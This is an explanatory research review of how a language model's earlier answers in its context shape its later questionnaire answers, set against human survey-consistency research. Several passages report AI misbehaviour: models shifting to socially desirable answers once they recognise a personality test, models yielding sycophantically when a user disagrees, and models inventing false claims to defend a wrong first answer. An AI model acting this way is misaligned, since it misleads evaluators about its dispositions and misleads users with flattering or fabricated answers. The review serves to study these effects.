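Peer and Gamliel (2011), in *Too Reliable To Be True?*, tested whether people answer less consistently when they cannot look back at their earlier answers. They gave 287 students an 18-item questionnaire about how much they enjoy demanding thought, with half of the items reverse-keyed. Some students answered on a single sheet of paper, where they could see all their answers. Others saw one, two or four items at a time on a computer screen and could not go back. Average scores were nearly the same in every group, but alpha was about 0.90 on paper and between 0.68 and 0.83 on screen.

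A second experiment, with 119 students, tested whether answering on paper made the difference. Alpha was 0.90 on paper, 0.88 when the whole questionnaire appeared on one screen, and 0.74 with one item per screen. By the formula for alpha, a drop from 0.90 to 0.74 on 18 items means that the average correlation between items fell from about 0.33 to 0.14. More than half of the apparent agreement seems to have depended on seeing the rest of the questionnaire.

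This evidence is tentative because only 25 students saw the full questionnaire on screen. In the first experiment, alpha was also lower with two items per screen than with one, which is hard to explain if only the visibility of earlier answers matters. Peer and Gamliel suspect that the reverse-keyed items interfered. Students who can see all the questions may also answer more consistently just because they understand them better. Still, this is the strongest evidence that people make their answers consistent with one another, and the closest parallel to removing earlier answers from a language model's context.

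### Items grouped by trait or scattered

Questionnaire designers have long disagreed about whether to keep items on the same trait together. Smith notes in *An Experimental Comparison of Clustered and Scattered Scale Items* (1983) that psychologists usually recommended scattering them. Schell and Oswald compared grouped and randomized items in *Item Grouping and Item Randomization in Personality Measurement* (2013) and found that item order had little effect on personality scores. Sparks and colleagues gave 600 adults a 15-item questionnaire about feeling like a burden and feeling they did not belong. Average scores and internal consistency (alpha) were similar whether the burden items came first, came last or were mixed with the others.

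Item order sometimes makes a small difference. Şahin gave 430 students a 30-item questionnaire about using the internet for unrelated things during lectures. Alpha was slightly higher on all five parts when Şahin grouped the items, for instance 0.905 instead of 0.869 for items about shopping. The average total was 69.2 with grouped items and 74.5 with scattered ones, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. Pawirosetiko (2022), in *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects*, also found that scattering raised scores and grouping lowered them, although people interpreted the items the same way.

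The arrangement of items can even make one trait look like two. *Discriminant Validity Where There Should Be None* (2014) describes an experiment on an established questionnaire that measured a single trait. The researchers divided its items into two arbitrary blocks separated by unrelated items. In the statistical analysis, the blocks appeared to measure different traits.

Steady scores are consistent with Knowles's results, because averages can stay the same while correlations change, as in the earlier example of copying between two 50/50 questions. Knowles found steady averages and rising reliability, and Peer and Gamliel found steady averages while alpha changed considerably.

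### Three explanations for consistency

AI researchers have borrowed three explanations from psychology for why later answers might agree with earlier ones. The best known is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's 1957 theory that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and often change a belief to reduce the discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do a very dull task and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task's enjoyability at an average of 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.05 for those who received $20 and −0.45 for those who told no lie. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, so those students had less need to persuade themselves that they had enjoyed the task. On a questionnaire, someone who has just condemned a white lie might feel similar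 discomfort about approving of another. The theory later inspired a study in which GPT-4o wrote essays.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from 1967, holds that when people's inner feelings are weak or unclear, they work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, from what they have said and done. The theory does not require them to feel discomfort about being inconsistent. As evidence, Bem described the dull-task experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess how a participant felt about the task. Their guesses showed the same pattern as the participants' own ratings. On a questionnaire, someone who has just given three answers in favour of honesty might conclude that they care about honesty and answer the fourth question accordingly. This is the human theory closest to the idea that a language model infers its character from the transcript.

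The third explanation is common-method bias, meaning correlations that arise because a researcher measured different things in the same way, such as with one questionnaire. Peer and Gamliel suggest that this may happen because respondents want to maintain an image of themselves as consistent and perhaps rational, or because they copy earlier answers to finish faster. Neither motive requires a change in what a person believes, whereas dissonance and self-perception both do. Peer and Gamliel's questionnaires were anonymous, so any students who were trying to look consistent were probably doing it largely for themselves.

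Later experiments found that discomfort plays a role in attitude change, which self-perception theory has trouble explaining. Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave people a placebo and had them write an essay against their own views. Those who expected the pill to make them tense barely changed their attitudes, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that dissonance applies when people act clearly against their attitudes, and self-perception applies when their actions roughly fit what they already think. By that account, self-perception would better explain answers to most questionnaires, since few items push people to contradict themselves outright.

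### What psychologists cannot test

All of these studies involve people who remember at least some of what they have said. Peer and Gamliel could remove earlier answers from the screen, but the students could still remember them, so it is unclear how much of the remaining alpha of 0.74 came from a trait and how much from memory. Leaving a month between items would give people time to forget their answers, but they might also change during that month. Earlier answers might still influence later ones, since surveyed consumers went on to act more in line with their intentions.

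An earlier response may have lasting effects on a person who cannot recall giving it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues reported in 2001 that patients with amnesia came to prefer art prints they had chosen earlier, much as healthy people did, despite remembering little about the choice. Part of such a shift may be an artefact, because choosing also reveals preferences that the first ranking did not capture.

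Psychologists could instead put each item to a different group of people, so that nobody answers more than one. They would get an average for every item, free of influence from the others, but no correlations, because correlating two items requires the same person to answer both. With a language model, a researcher can put every item to the same model, each in a fresh context, and repeat the procedure as often as necessary.

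## The same questionnaire in one conversation and in separate ones

Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models a 120-item personality test, both item by item and as one continuous conversation. The models, all from 2023 or 2024, were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama.

The researchers mainly tested whether a model would give the same answers after a small change to the test. They ran the questionnaire three times with the items in the same order, and varied one thing between runs: the temperature, the instructions, the wording of the items, or the wording or order of the answer options. They kept the temperature at 0 except when testing its effect. The agreement rate is the share of items that got the same score in all three runs.

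Models do not always give the same answer when an item is repeated. When each item had its own conversation and nothing changed between runs, agreement rates ranged from 84 to 100 percent. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a lower figure for 50 models. Each model answered three items twice. Each prompt contained only one item and was identical both times, and the two answers matched exactly 70.5 percent of the time.

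### Agreement between runs in the same order

Keeping the history of earlier questions and answers raised agreement in 26 of the 35 comparisons (seven models and five kinds of change), lowered it in eight and made no difference in one. The effect on agreement ranged from a rise of 63 points to a fall of 25.

| Model | What changed between runs | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
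| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of answer options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wording of answer options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | Order of answer options | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Wording of answer options | 61.7% | 36.7% |

Sandhan and colleagues think that earlier questions and answers help by serving as worked examples. To test this, they limited GPT-3.5-Turbo's history to its most recent answers. The more answers they included, the closer its ratings came to those it gave with the full history. But a longer excerpt is closer to the full transcript, so this would happen whatever the model takes from its earlier answers.

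They attribute the falls mostly to small models that make poor use of context. This can't be the whole explanation, since one of the largest falls was in Llama-3.1-405B, the biggest Llama they tested. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering, did even worse, with its agreement rate falling from 64.2 to 14.2 percent when it could refer to its earlier answers. According to the researchers, it sometimes tried to match those answers, sometimes went with the majority of them, and sometimes guessed what pattern the user expected.

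Copying earlier answers can increase agreement between runs as well as agreement among the answers in one run, so a rise from 45 to 91 percent in agreement between runs need not mean that the model has a steadier character. Suppose a model answers every Yes-or-No item at random when asked separately, so that three runs agree on an item a quarter of the time. Now suppose that in a single conversation it says Yes to the first item 90 percent of the time and then repeats that first answer throughout. Three runs will agree on every item with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 percent. The agreement rate has nearly tripled, although the model has a view on at most one item.

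The GPT-4-Turbo result could also arise without copying. A model may favour a particular letter or position in the list of options, so its answers change when the options are reordered. A few earlier answers in the context might make it clearer which letter stands for which rating, and the model would then express the same disposition more reliably. The agreement rate can't distinguish this from copying.

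Sandhan and colleagues also checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. They found 38 pairs of items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Models usually answered similar items alike, but often failed to give opposite answers to opposite items. Repeating the same answer letter would produce this pattern, but so would the bias toward agreeing that Meyer and colleagues found in fresh contexts. The model's earlier answers in the conversation therefore need not be the cause.

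### Changed profiles and a falsified history

Adding history also changed the trait profiles, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. If one researcher used separate conversations and another used a single conversation, both could get repeatable results but describe the same model's character differently.

To see which version was more accurate, Sandhan and colleagues had the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters, from works such as *Harry Potter*, whose personalities people had already rated. Letting the models refer to their earlier answers made their performances much more repeatable but only slightly more accurate. The agreement rate rose from about 35 percent to 51 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 48 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. The average error compared with the human ratings fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers gave an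 error of 8.21.

The researchers then tried three item orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The GPT models' profiles hardly changed, much like those of the people Schell and Oswald tested. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed noticeably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Copying affects a trait score more when items are grouped, because the other items on that trait come right after the first answer.

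The most direct test of copying used a transcript altered to show the model answering (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", to every previous item. Without this change, the models chose (c) for only two or three of the 120 items. With the altered transcript, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models relied partly on an intrinsic personality, while the other two answered purely from the history. This difference matches the models' sensitivity to item order. But a long series of identical answers is an extreme context, and any model good at continuing patterns might continue this one. Option (c) also scores 3 on both regular and reverse-keyed items, so the test can't distinguish copying a letter from adopting a neutral stance. Filling the history with "Very Accurate"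 would have been more informative, although a model that copies letters and one that infers a habit of agreeing would both agree with everything. A history of consistent stances, with "Very Inaccurate" on the reverse-keyed items, would show whether a model follows the letters or the meaning of the answers.

The GPT models' profiles changed most when history was present, yet hardly depended on the order of the items in it. This is puzzling because the order should have mattered if the models were adjusting later answers to agree with particular early ones. A model that responds differently once it is partway through a personality test would produce both results.

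### 250 orders of the same questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested the effect of question order on a much larger scale. They gave open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the questions one at a time, in 250 random orders, with the earlier questions and answers still in its context. The researchers then calculated how much each item's ratings varied across the 250 runs.

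Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale. An item that gets a 4 in nine orders out of ten and a 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A few items that vary widely could also produce that average while the rest stay the same. The researchers add that large models may look steadier partly because their ratings are more extreme, which leaves less room to vary.

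These runs were at temperature 0, and only the order of the questions changed. Order can affect an answer only through what is already in the context, so apart from the tiny computational differences described earlier, the standard deviation measures how much the preceding conversation influences each rating. The main runs support the claim that ratings depend on the conversation in which the model gives them. This is narrower than Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that current models may lack the architecture for truly consistent behaviour. The runs don't show whether the earlier answers or just the earlier questions are responsible, because shuffling moves both.

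The researchers also compared runs with and without history. For this they varied the wording of the questions instead of their order, because shuffling should change nothing when each question has its own conversation and the temperature is 0. Another language model wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Without history, an answer could vary only because its own question was worded differently, while with history it could also be affected by the wording of every earlier question and any changes in the answers to those questions.

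Conversation history greatly increased the variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. Both results are statistically significant at p < 0.001, but the second is weak evidence about other large models. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which cannot give a p-value below 0.125 with only four pairs of numbers, so they must have compared something more numerous than models, presumably questionnaire items. The low p-value therefore shows only that these four models became steadier across many items.

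### How history can raise agreement and lower it

Keeping the conversation history usually made runs agree more in the tests by Sandhan and colleagues, whereas Tosato and colleagues found large differences between runs that kept their history. The results differ mostly because Sandhan's team kept the items in the same order and Tosato's team shuffled them.

A hypothetical model answers a ten-item questionnaire at temperature 0. When each item is asked in a separate conversation, the model always rates five of them 4 and the other five 2. When all ten are asked in a single conversation, it gives the first item its usual rating and then repeats that rating for the other nine.

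| How the researcher asks the ten items | Answers within a run | Standard deviation of each item across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, in any order | Half 4, half 2 | 0 |
| One conversation, always in the same order | All the same | 0 |
| One conversation, in random orders | All the same | 1 |

In the last case, half the runs consist entirely of 4s and the other half entirely of 2s. Each run looks perfectly coherent, but the two halves disagree on every item. Because the model copies its earlier answers, its answers agree within a conversation but differ between conversations that ask the questions in a different order. A researcher who always used the questionnaire's published order would see the agreement and miss the differences.

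The two teams' results are closer where they made similar comparisons. Both tested reworded items with and without history. In the earlier study, rewording with history lowered agreement from 55.0 to 50.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 46.7 to 73.3 percent in the 70B Llama model and from 54.2 to 63.3 percent in the 405B model. That fits the split between small and large models that Tosato and colleagues found. GPT-3.5-Turbo also became less consistent, but OpenAI has not published its size.

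Reasoning seems to make runs differ in a similar way. In most of the models Tosato and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, ratings varied more when the model reasoned before answering. Yet the models generally became more certain of each individual rating, where the researchers could measure this. A likely reason is that a model reasons differently in each run, and only one rating fits the reasoning it has written. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so part of the variation came from random sampling rather than the order of the questions.

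Two other recent studies found order effects in models on questions where people showed no clear effect. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), researchers varied whether a man or a woman came first in scenarios about professions. The order strongly affected the responses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in ways that depended on the profession, but had no significant effect on people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing in which questions about nearby and distant sites came in random order. Order shifted one estimate of how much distance matters by 0.10 to 0.37 in four open-weight models and by 0.04 in people, a shift indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not directly test the difference between models and people, so they do not claim that the models were more sensitive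 to order.

### Counting disagreements in both orders

As the copying rule described earlier implies, comparing Yes rates in two orders can miss copying altogether. Kang looks at pairs of answers instead, using the QQ equality. It holds when the probability that a respondent gives different answers to two questions is the same in both orders:

P(answers differ, A first) = P(answers differ, B first)

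The name stands for "quantum question", because the equality follows from a model of question order that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The order can change the Yes rates, as long as the share of people who answer Yes to one question and No to the other stays the same, as it did at about 22 percent in the Clinton–Gore poll. Wang and colleagues found that the equality holds closely across 72 sets of human data.

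It would be convenient if copying broke the equality, because researchers could then use it as a test. Kang proves that simple copying satisfies it exactly. If a model repeats its first answer with probability r, the two answers can differ only when it doesn't copy. With p_A and p_B as the probabilities of Yes when each question comes first, the probability of different answers is

(1 − r) · [p_A(1 − p_B) + (1 − p_A)p_B]

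The probability that the two answers differ is the same whether A or B comes first. In the earlier example, with Yes rates of 80 and 40 percent and r at 0.5, that probability is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 28 percent, even though changing the order shifts each Yes rate by 20 points.

Unequal copying breaks the equality unless the two questions have equal Yes rates. With the unequal copying rates used earlier (0.8 after a Yes and 0.2 after a No), the answers to these two questions differ 16 percent of the time when A comes first and 40 percent when B does. A violation would therefore be a clue about how a model copies, but a model that satisfies the equality may still be copying heavily.

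Kang then tried the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old opinion surveys, three were versions of these with the names changed, and five were new. Kang read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers. Kang then inserted each possible answer to the first question into the conversation, one at a time, and read the probabilities of the answers to the second.

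Thirteen pairs broke the equality and five satisfied it, but these results mean little because the model was nearly certain of most of its answers. A model that says Yes to both questions almost every time satisfies the equality whether it has two firm opinions or has one and copies its earlier answer. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the likelier answer had a probability above 99 percent in more than half of the measurements. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent barely helped, since it was still nearly certain on seven of the eight pairs Kang tried this way.

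The choice of labels also affected the results. For 13 pairs, the model answered with the letters A and B, and Kang swapped which letter stood for which answer. The swap didn't change what the questions and answers meant, but it changed the verdict for four pairs. For another pair, the difference between the two disagreement probabilities went from −0.56 to +0.92.

For one pair of questions, when question A came first, the model answered Yes to both 39 percent of the time and No to both 61 percent of the time. When B came first, it always answered No to both. The order had a large effect, but the two answers always agreed within a conversation, so the equality held perfectly. The 39 percent is an average of two very different results, about 68 percent with one assignment of letters and 9 percent with the other.

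Kang recommends checking for near-certain answers before interpreting any such statistic. Log-odds can still show changes in near-certain answers, but those changes would almost never change the answer a user sees.

### When the model recognizes the test

Asking each item in a separate conversation removes the model's earlier answers, but it also makes the personality test harder to recognize. A model that sees only "I worry about things" has little reason to think it is taking a test, whereas twenty such statements make it obvious.

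In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, varying the size from 1 to 20 items, and gave each batch in a fresh context. As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores moved toward the more socially desirable end of every trait.

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
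|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people, which is very large for a personality questionnaire. Other models shifted in the same direction. When prompts contained 10 items instead of 1, the change was 0.98 human standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

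The model gave all the ratings in a batch in one reply, so pressure to be consistent with its earlier answers might have contributed to the shift. But when Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single item and told it that it was taking a Big Five personality test, its answers shifted about as much as they did with five items in a prompt, even though it had no earlier answers to agree with. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify the source of five randomly chosen items more than 90 percent of the time. Shuffling the items hardly affected the shift. Rewriting them all as reverse-keyed items roughly halved it, so a tendency to agree with statements may explain some of it but not all.

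This could explain why the GPT models' profiles changed when they had a history but not when its order changed. The models would be able to recognize what kind of test they were taking from any collection of personality items, in any order. Nobody has shown that this happened in that experiment, but the explanation doesn't require the models to copy their earlier answers.

When GPT-4 was given one item per prompt, its scores were mostly near the midpoint of 3. A bias toward agreeing can also produce such scores on a balanced questionnaire, so answers to isolated items don't necessarily reveal the model's real character.

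O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar shift in medical questionnaires. Four OpenAI models answered four questionnaires, on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle, as "a random member of the public". They received the items either in separate requests or all together, with 100 trials for each combination. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly healthier answers when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. The clearest exception was the same model's alcohol score, which rose from 2.5 to 5.2.

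O'Malley favours social desirability as the explanation, but notes that a longer prompt might also encourage a more clinical style, or that a mixture of positive and negative items might pull ratings toward the middle. The human averages that O'Malley lists for reference suggest that a model that can see the whole questionnaire may just be better at imitating an ordinary person. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the score was closer to the human average when the items appeared together. On the lifestyle questionnaire, where the human average was 73.9, the models scored between 60 and 64 with separate items and between 71 and 75 with all of them together. O'Malley warns against formal comparisons with these averages, because they come from particular populations.

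Self-consistency pressure is a poor explanation for the direction of these shifts. If the first answer indicates severe symptoms, pressure to agree with it should keep the later answers severe too. Something else has to make the early answers indicate milder symptoms, though the model could then spread the change by copying those answers. A researcher could check this by looking only at the first rating in each batch. The model has read all the questions by then but answered none, so a shift in that rating cannot come from its own earlier answers.

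O'Malley tested 2024 versions of the models in April 2025 and has called for the same test on current ones. GPT-5, a newer model, also gave flattering answers about itself. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that it averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 among people. These averages could reflect training, recognition of the test or both.

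## Experiments that insert or alter the model's earlier answers

Repeating a questionnaire cannot establish whether one answer caused another, as the comparison between the urn and a hidden trait showed. A researcher can find out by inserting the earlier answer and then changing it while leaving every other word the same. If the researcher can read the model's probabilities directly, two transcripts are enough to calculate the coupling, by subtracting one probability from the other. Sandhan and colleagues used an extreme version of this method when they falsified the model's history.

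### A secret number that exists only once someone writes it down

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applied this method to a game much like twenty questions. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experiment's software wrote the "DONE" itself, as well as the answers to five yes-or-no questions that followed, so every run of the game contained exactly the same text.

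At six points in the game, the software saved the model's internal state. For each test question, it restored a fresh copy of that state, added the question, and read the probability of every possible answer without letting the model write anything. Because each question had its own copy, no question could affect the results for another.

When the model was asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten possibilities. The model might have favored the same number in every run, but no run could have had its own hidden choice, because all the runs had the same text and therefore the same state. This follows from how the models work and would be true whatever the measurements had shown.

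Shkolnikov then told the model in its instructions that its secret choice was option 8, and the model gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. In another version, the software drew a choice at random from the model's probabilities and wrote it into the history. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99 percent of branches. Its explanations matched too, so a model could give a reason for a choice that was drawn at random.

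The experiment also suggests another interpretation of earlier work by Luo and colleagues, who repeatedly asked models for their secret and took the changing answers as a sign that an internal belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the text contained no choice, and almost none when it did.

Here a random draw clearly came to look like a settled preference, but the conditions were about as favourable to that result as one could design. The model had no reason to prefer one number over another, and the later question asked it to report its earlier choice, so it was right to follow the text. Each question on a questionnaire asks about something new, and the model may already have a view on it.

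### Long histories of Yes and No

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had models judge whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Models often do have a view on such questions, though none of them is about values. Companies often run many such items through one conversation to save money, and Temkit wanted to know whether a run of rejections affects the next verdict.

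The experiment covered 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 63 test items. Each model was to judge each item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of several inserted histories. A history consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers that were 90 percent No, 90 percent Yes or evenly split. The experiment took 84,088 calls in total.

By Temkit's measure, history shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average. The shift was about four points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 to 13 for the small models GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. In 15.3 percent of comparisons, the model's most common answer with history differed from its most common answer in a fresh context, ranging from 6 percent for meals to 29 percent for code. Some of these reversals would have happened by chance, since two sets of ten fresh answers can also differ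 in their most common answer.

The direction of the shift is much less clear. Temkit concludes that models move toward the majority of their earlier answers, and that earlier No answers have about one and a half times as much effect as Yes answers. But the paper's formula implies something else. It defines the score as the change in the probability of the history's majority answer, or of No if the history is evenly split, so a negative score means that the model gave that answer less often than in a fresh context.

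| Inserted history | Average score | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% No | −0.113 | No becomes less likely by 11 points |
| Half Yes, half No | −0.101 | No becomes less likely by 10 points |
| 90% Yes | +0.053 | Yes becomes more likely by 5 points |

Taken literally, the scores mean that all three histories made the models say Yes more often, with the largest increase after the mostly-No history. The average shift would then be about nine points toward Yes. The figure of five comes from averaging scores that count No in two cases and Yes in the third. Two other results in the paper fit this reading. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano gave Yes a 13 percent probability on the code questions, and that probability rose after both mostly-No and mostly-Yes histories. Temkit lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten in a fresh context and accepted ten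 times out of ten after a mostly-No history.

If that reading is right, the models showed the opposite of self-consistency pressure, because they were more likely to say Yes after a history of No than after a history of Yes. This may be a contrast effect. The inserted answers were all correct, so a mostly-No history about code was also a history of mostly bad code, and a mediocre program may look acceptable after nine terrible ones. The histories therefore differed in their questions as well as their answers. A cleaner experiment would keep the same programs in the history and switch only the verdicts.

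Temkit found that the effect was more than twice as large on items where the model was uncertain (0.36 standard deviations) as on items where it was certain (0.15), a result that matters whichever way the answers moved. An item counted as certain if the model always gave the same answer in fresh contexts, and as uncertain if it gave its less common answer more than about a fifth of the time. The larger effect on uncertain items matches Feldman and Lynch's theory, which predicts that people rely on earlier answers most when they have no firm opinion. Part of the difference is arithmetic, though, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50 percent much further than one near 0 or 100.

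Histories of 5 and 50 answers had about the same effect. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five answers, so one or two might be enough for the full effect. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, five mostly-No exchanges had the same effect whether they came at the start, came at the end, or were scattered throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50. Temkit interprets this as evidence that five one-sided answers are enough wherever they appear. But the scores in that test were between −0.36 and −0.39, and a fully balanced history of 50 had already produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 in the same two models on the same kind of item. The five exchanges may therefore have had no effect in any position.

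Earlier judgments seem to matter more than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced the balanced history with 50 trivia questions, the scores shrank to −0.05 and −0.18. A model may respond differently once it is partway through a series of evaluations, much as GPT-4 did when it could detect that it was taking a personality test.

About 7 percent of replies (22 percent for Claude Opus 4.6) gave no clear Yes or No, often because the model answered that it depended on the circumstances. Temkit recalculated the overall effect under the two most extreme assumptions about what those replies would have been. The effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.03 under one assumption and rose to 0.32 under the other. Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the average effect is much less certain than one might expect from 84,088 calls.

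### Defending an early mistake

Researchers can use factual questions to check whether a model sticks to an earlier answer that it has the knowledge to reject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had ever met two given conditions, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. These were hard to answer without working through some steps, but the models nearly always began with Yes or No and explained afterwards.

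When the first word was wrong, the explanation usually contained a false claim to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, although their product is 9685. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 version, a third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, rejected 94 percent. They called this snowballing, because one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

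The models wrote these mistakes themselves, so the experiment lacks the control that inserted answers provide. The separate check was also an easier question than the original. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, its correct answer was always No, so a habit of answering No would raise the percentages. Asking the models to reason step by step greatly reduced the errors, to 10 percent or less for prime numbers and to none for senators. Reasoning first removes the early answer that a model might try to stay consistent with, but it also lets the model do the calculation, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the problem came from consistency.

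In a later experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers set the share of wrong answers in the history of a long task and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models, including larger ones, made more errors when the history contained more. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with mistakes that came either from the user or from the model's own earlier turns. In the second case, the transcript showed the model giving a wrong answer, and the user then asked the same question again without comment. Mistakes in the context cut the performance of strong models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. One might have expected the repeated question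 to help, since a person who hears the same question twice might suspect that the first answer was wrong.

Performance also fell by at least another 14 percent as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Temkit found no such growth in the effect between 5 and 50 answers, but the experiments were quite different. In their repetition test, Nam and colleagues used small models and repeated one wrong answer to one question, while Temkit's histories contained correct answers about many different items.

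Nam and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to testing values. They took 56 controversial claims, such as one that employers should be allowed to track their employees, and asked each model 50 times whether it agreed. They then put the opposite of its usual view into the context and asked again. Models sometimes switched to the inserted view, whether it appeared as the user's opinion or as their own earlier answer. This shows that an inserted answer can override a stance on the same question. For self-consistency to shape answers across a questionnaire, an inserted answer would also have to change answers to different questions. For example, a view on tracking employees would have to affect the model's answer about reading their email.

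### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, left the model's earlier answer in place and had the user describe it wrongly. The idea comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which psychologists secretly swap what people have chosen and many fail to notice. Wu first ran a version with 50 people, who picked the better of two chatbot replies and then justified their choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants did not point out 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply.

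In the version for language models, 15 models each compared 200 pairs of replies and explained their choices. If a model had chosen B, the user congratulated it on preferring A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the false description at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 percent.

The models had a large advantage over the people because their original choice and reasons were still in the context. Wu repeated the test with models that had given only a letter and no reasons. Acceptance of the false descriptions rose significantly in four of the 15 models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected nearly every false description, presumably because the letter was enough for them to detect the change, and one model did better without the reasons.

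In a third condition, the user described the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models for which Wu ran this condition properly, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. So most of the models could tell what they had chosen, but they usually abandoned it when the user disagreed.

Here, sycophancy was far stronger than any competing tendency to keep the earlier answer, even though the model had just written out its reasons. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are bound by positions they have taken. The tendency could still affect answers to questionnaires, where the user offers no opinion and even a weak influence could decide a close question. The models were also judging pairs of replies on which human raters often disagree, so many of their initial preferences may have been weak.

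### Whether inserted answers are too unnatural

In all of these experiments, the inserted answer may be one the model would never have given, in which case the model's reaction tells us little about ordinary conversations. This is mainly a problem when the model's answer is firm and the experimenter inserts the opposite. It matters less for close questions. If a model says Yes 30 percent of the time, a transcript with an inserted Yes is identical to the one that 30 percent of its natural runs would produce. Shkolnikov went further and drew the inserted choice from the model's own probabilities.

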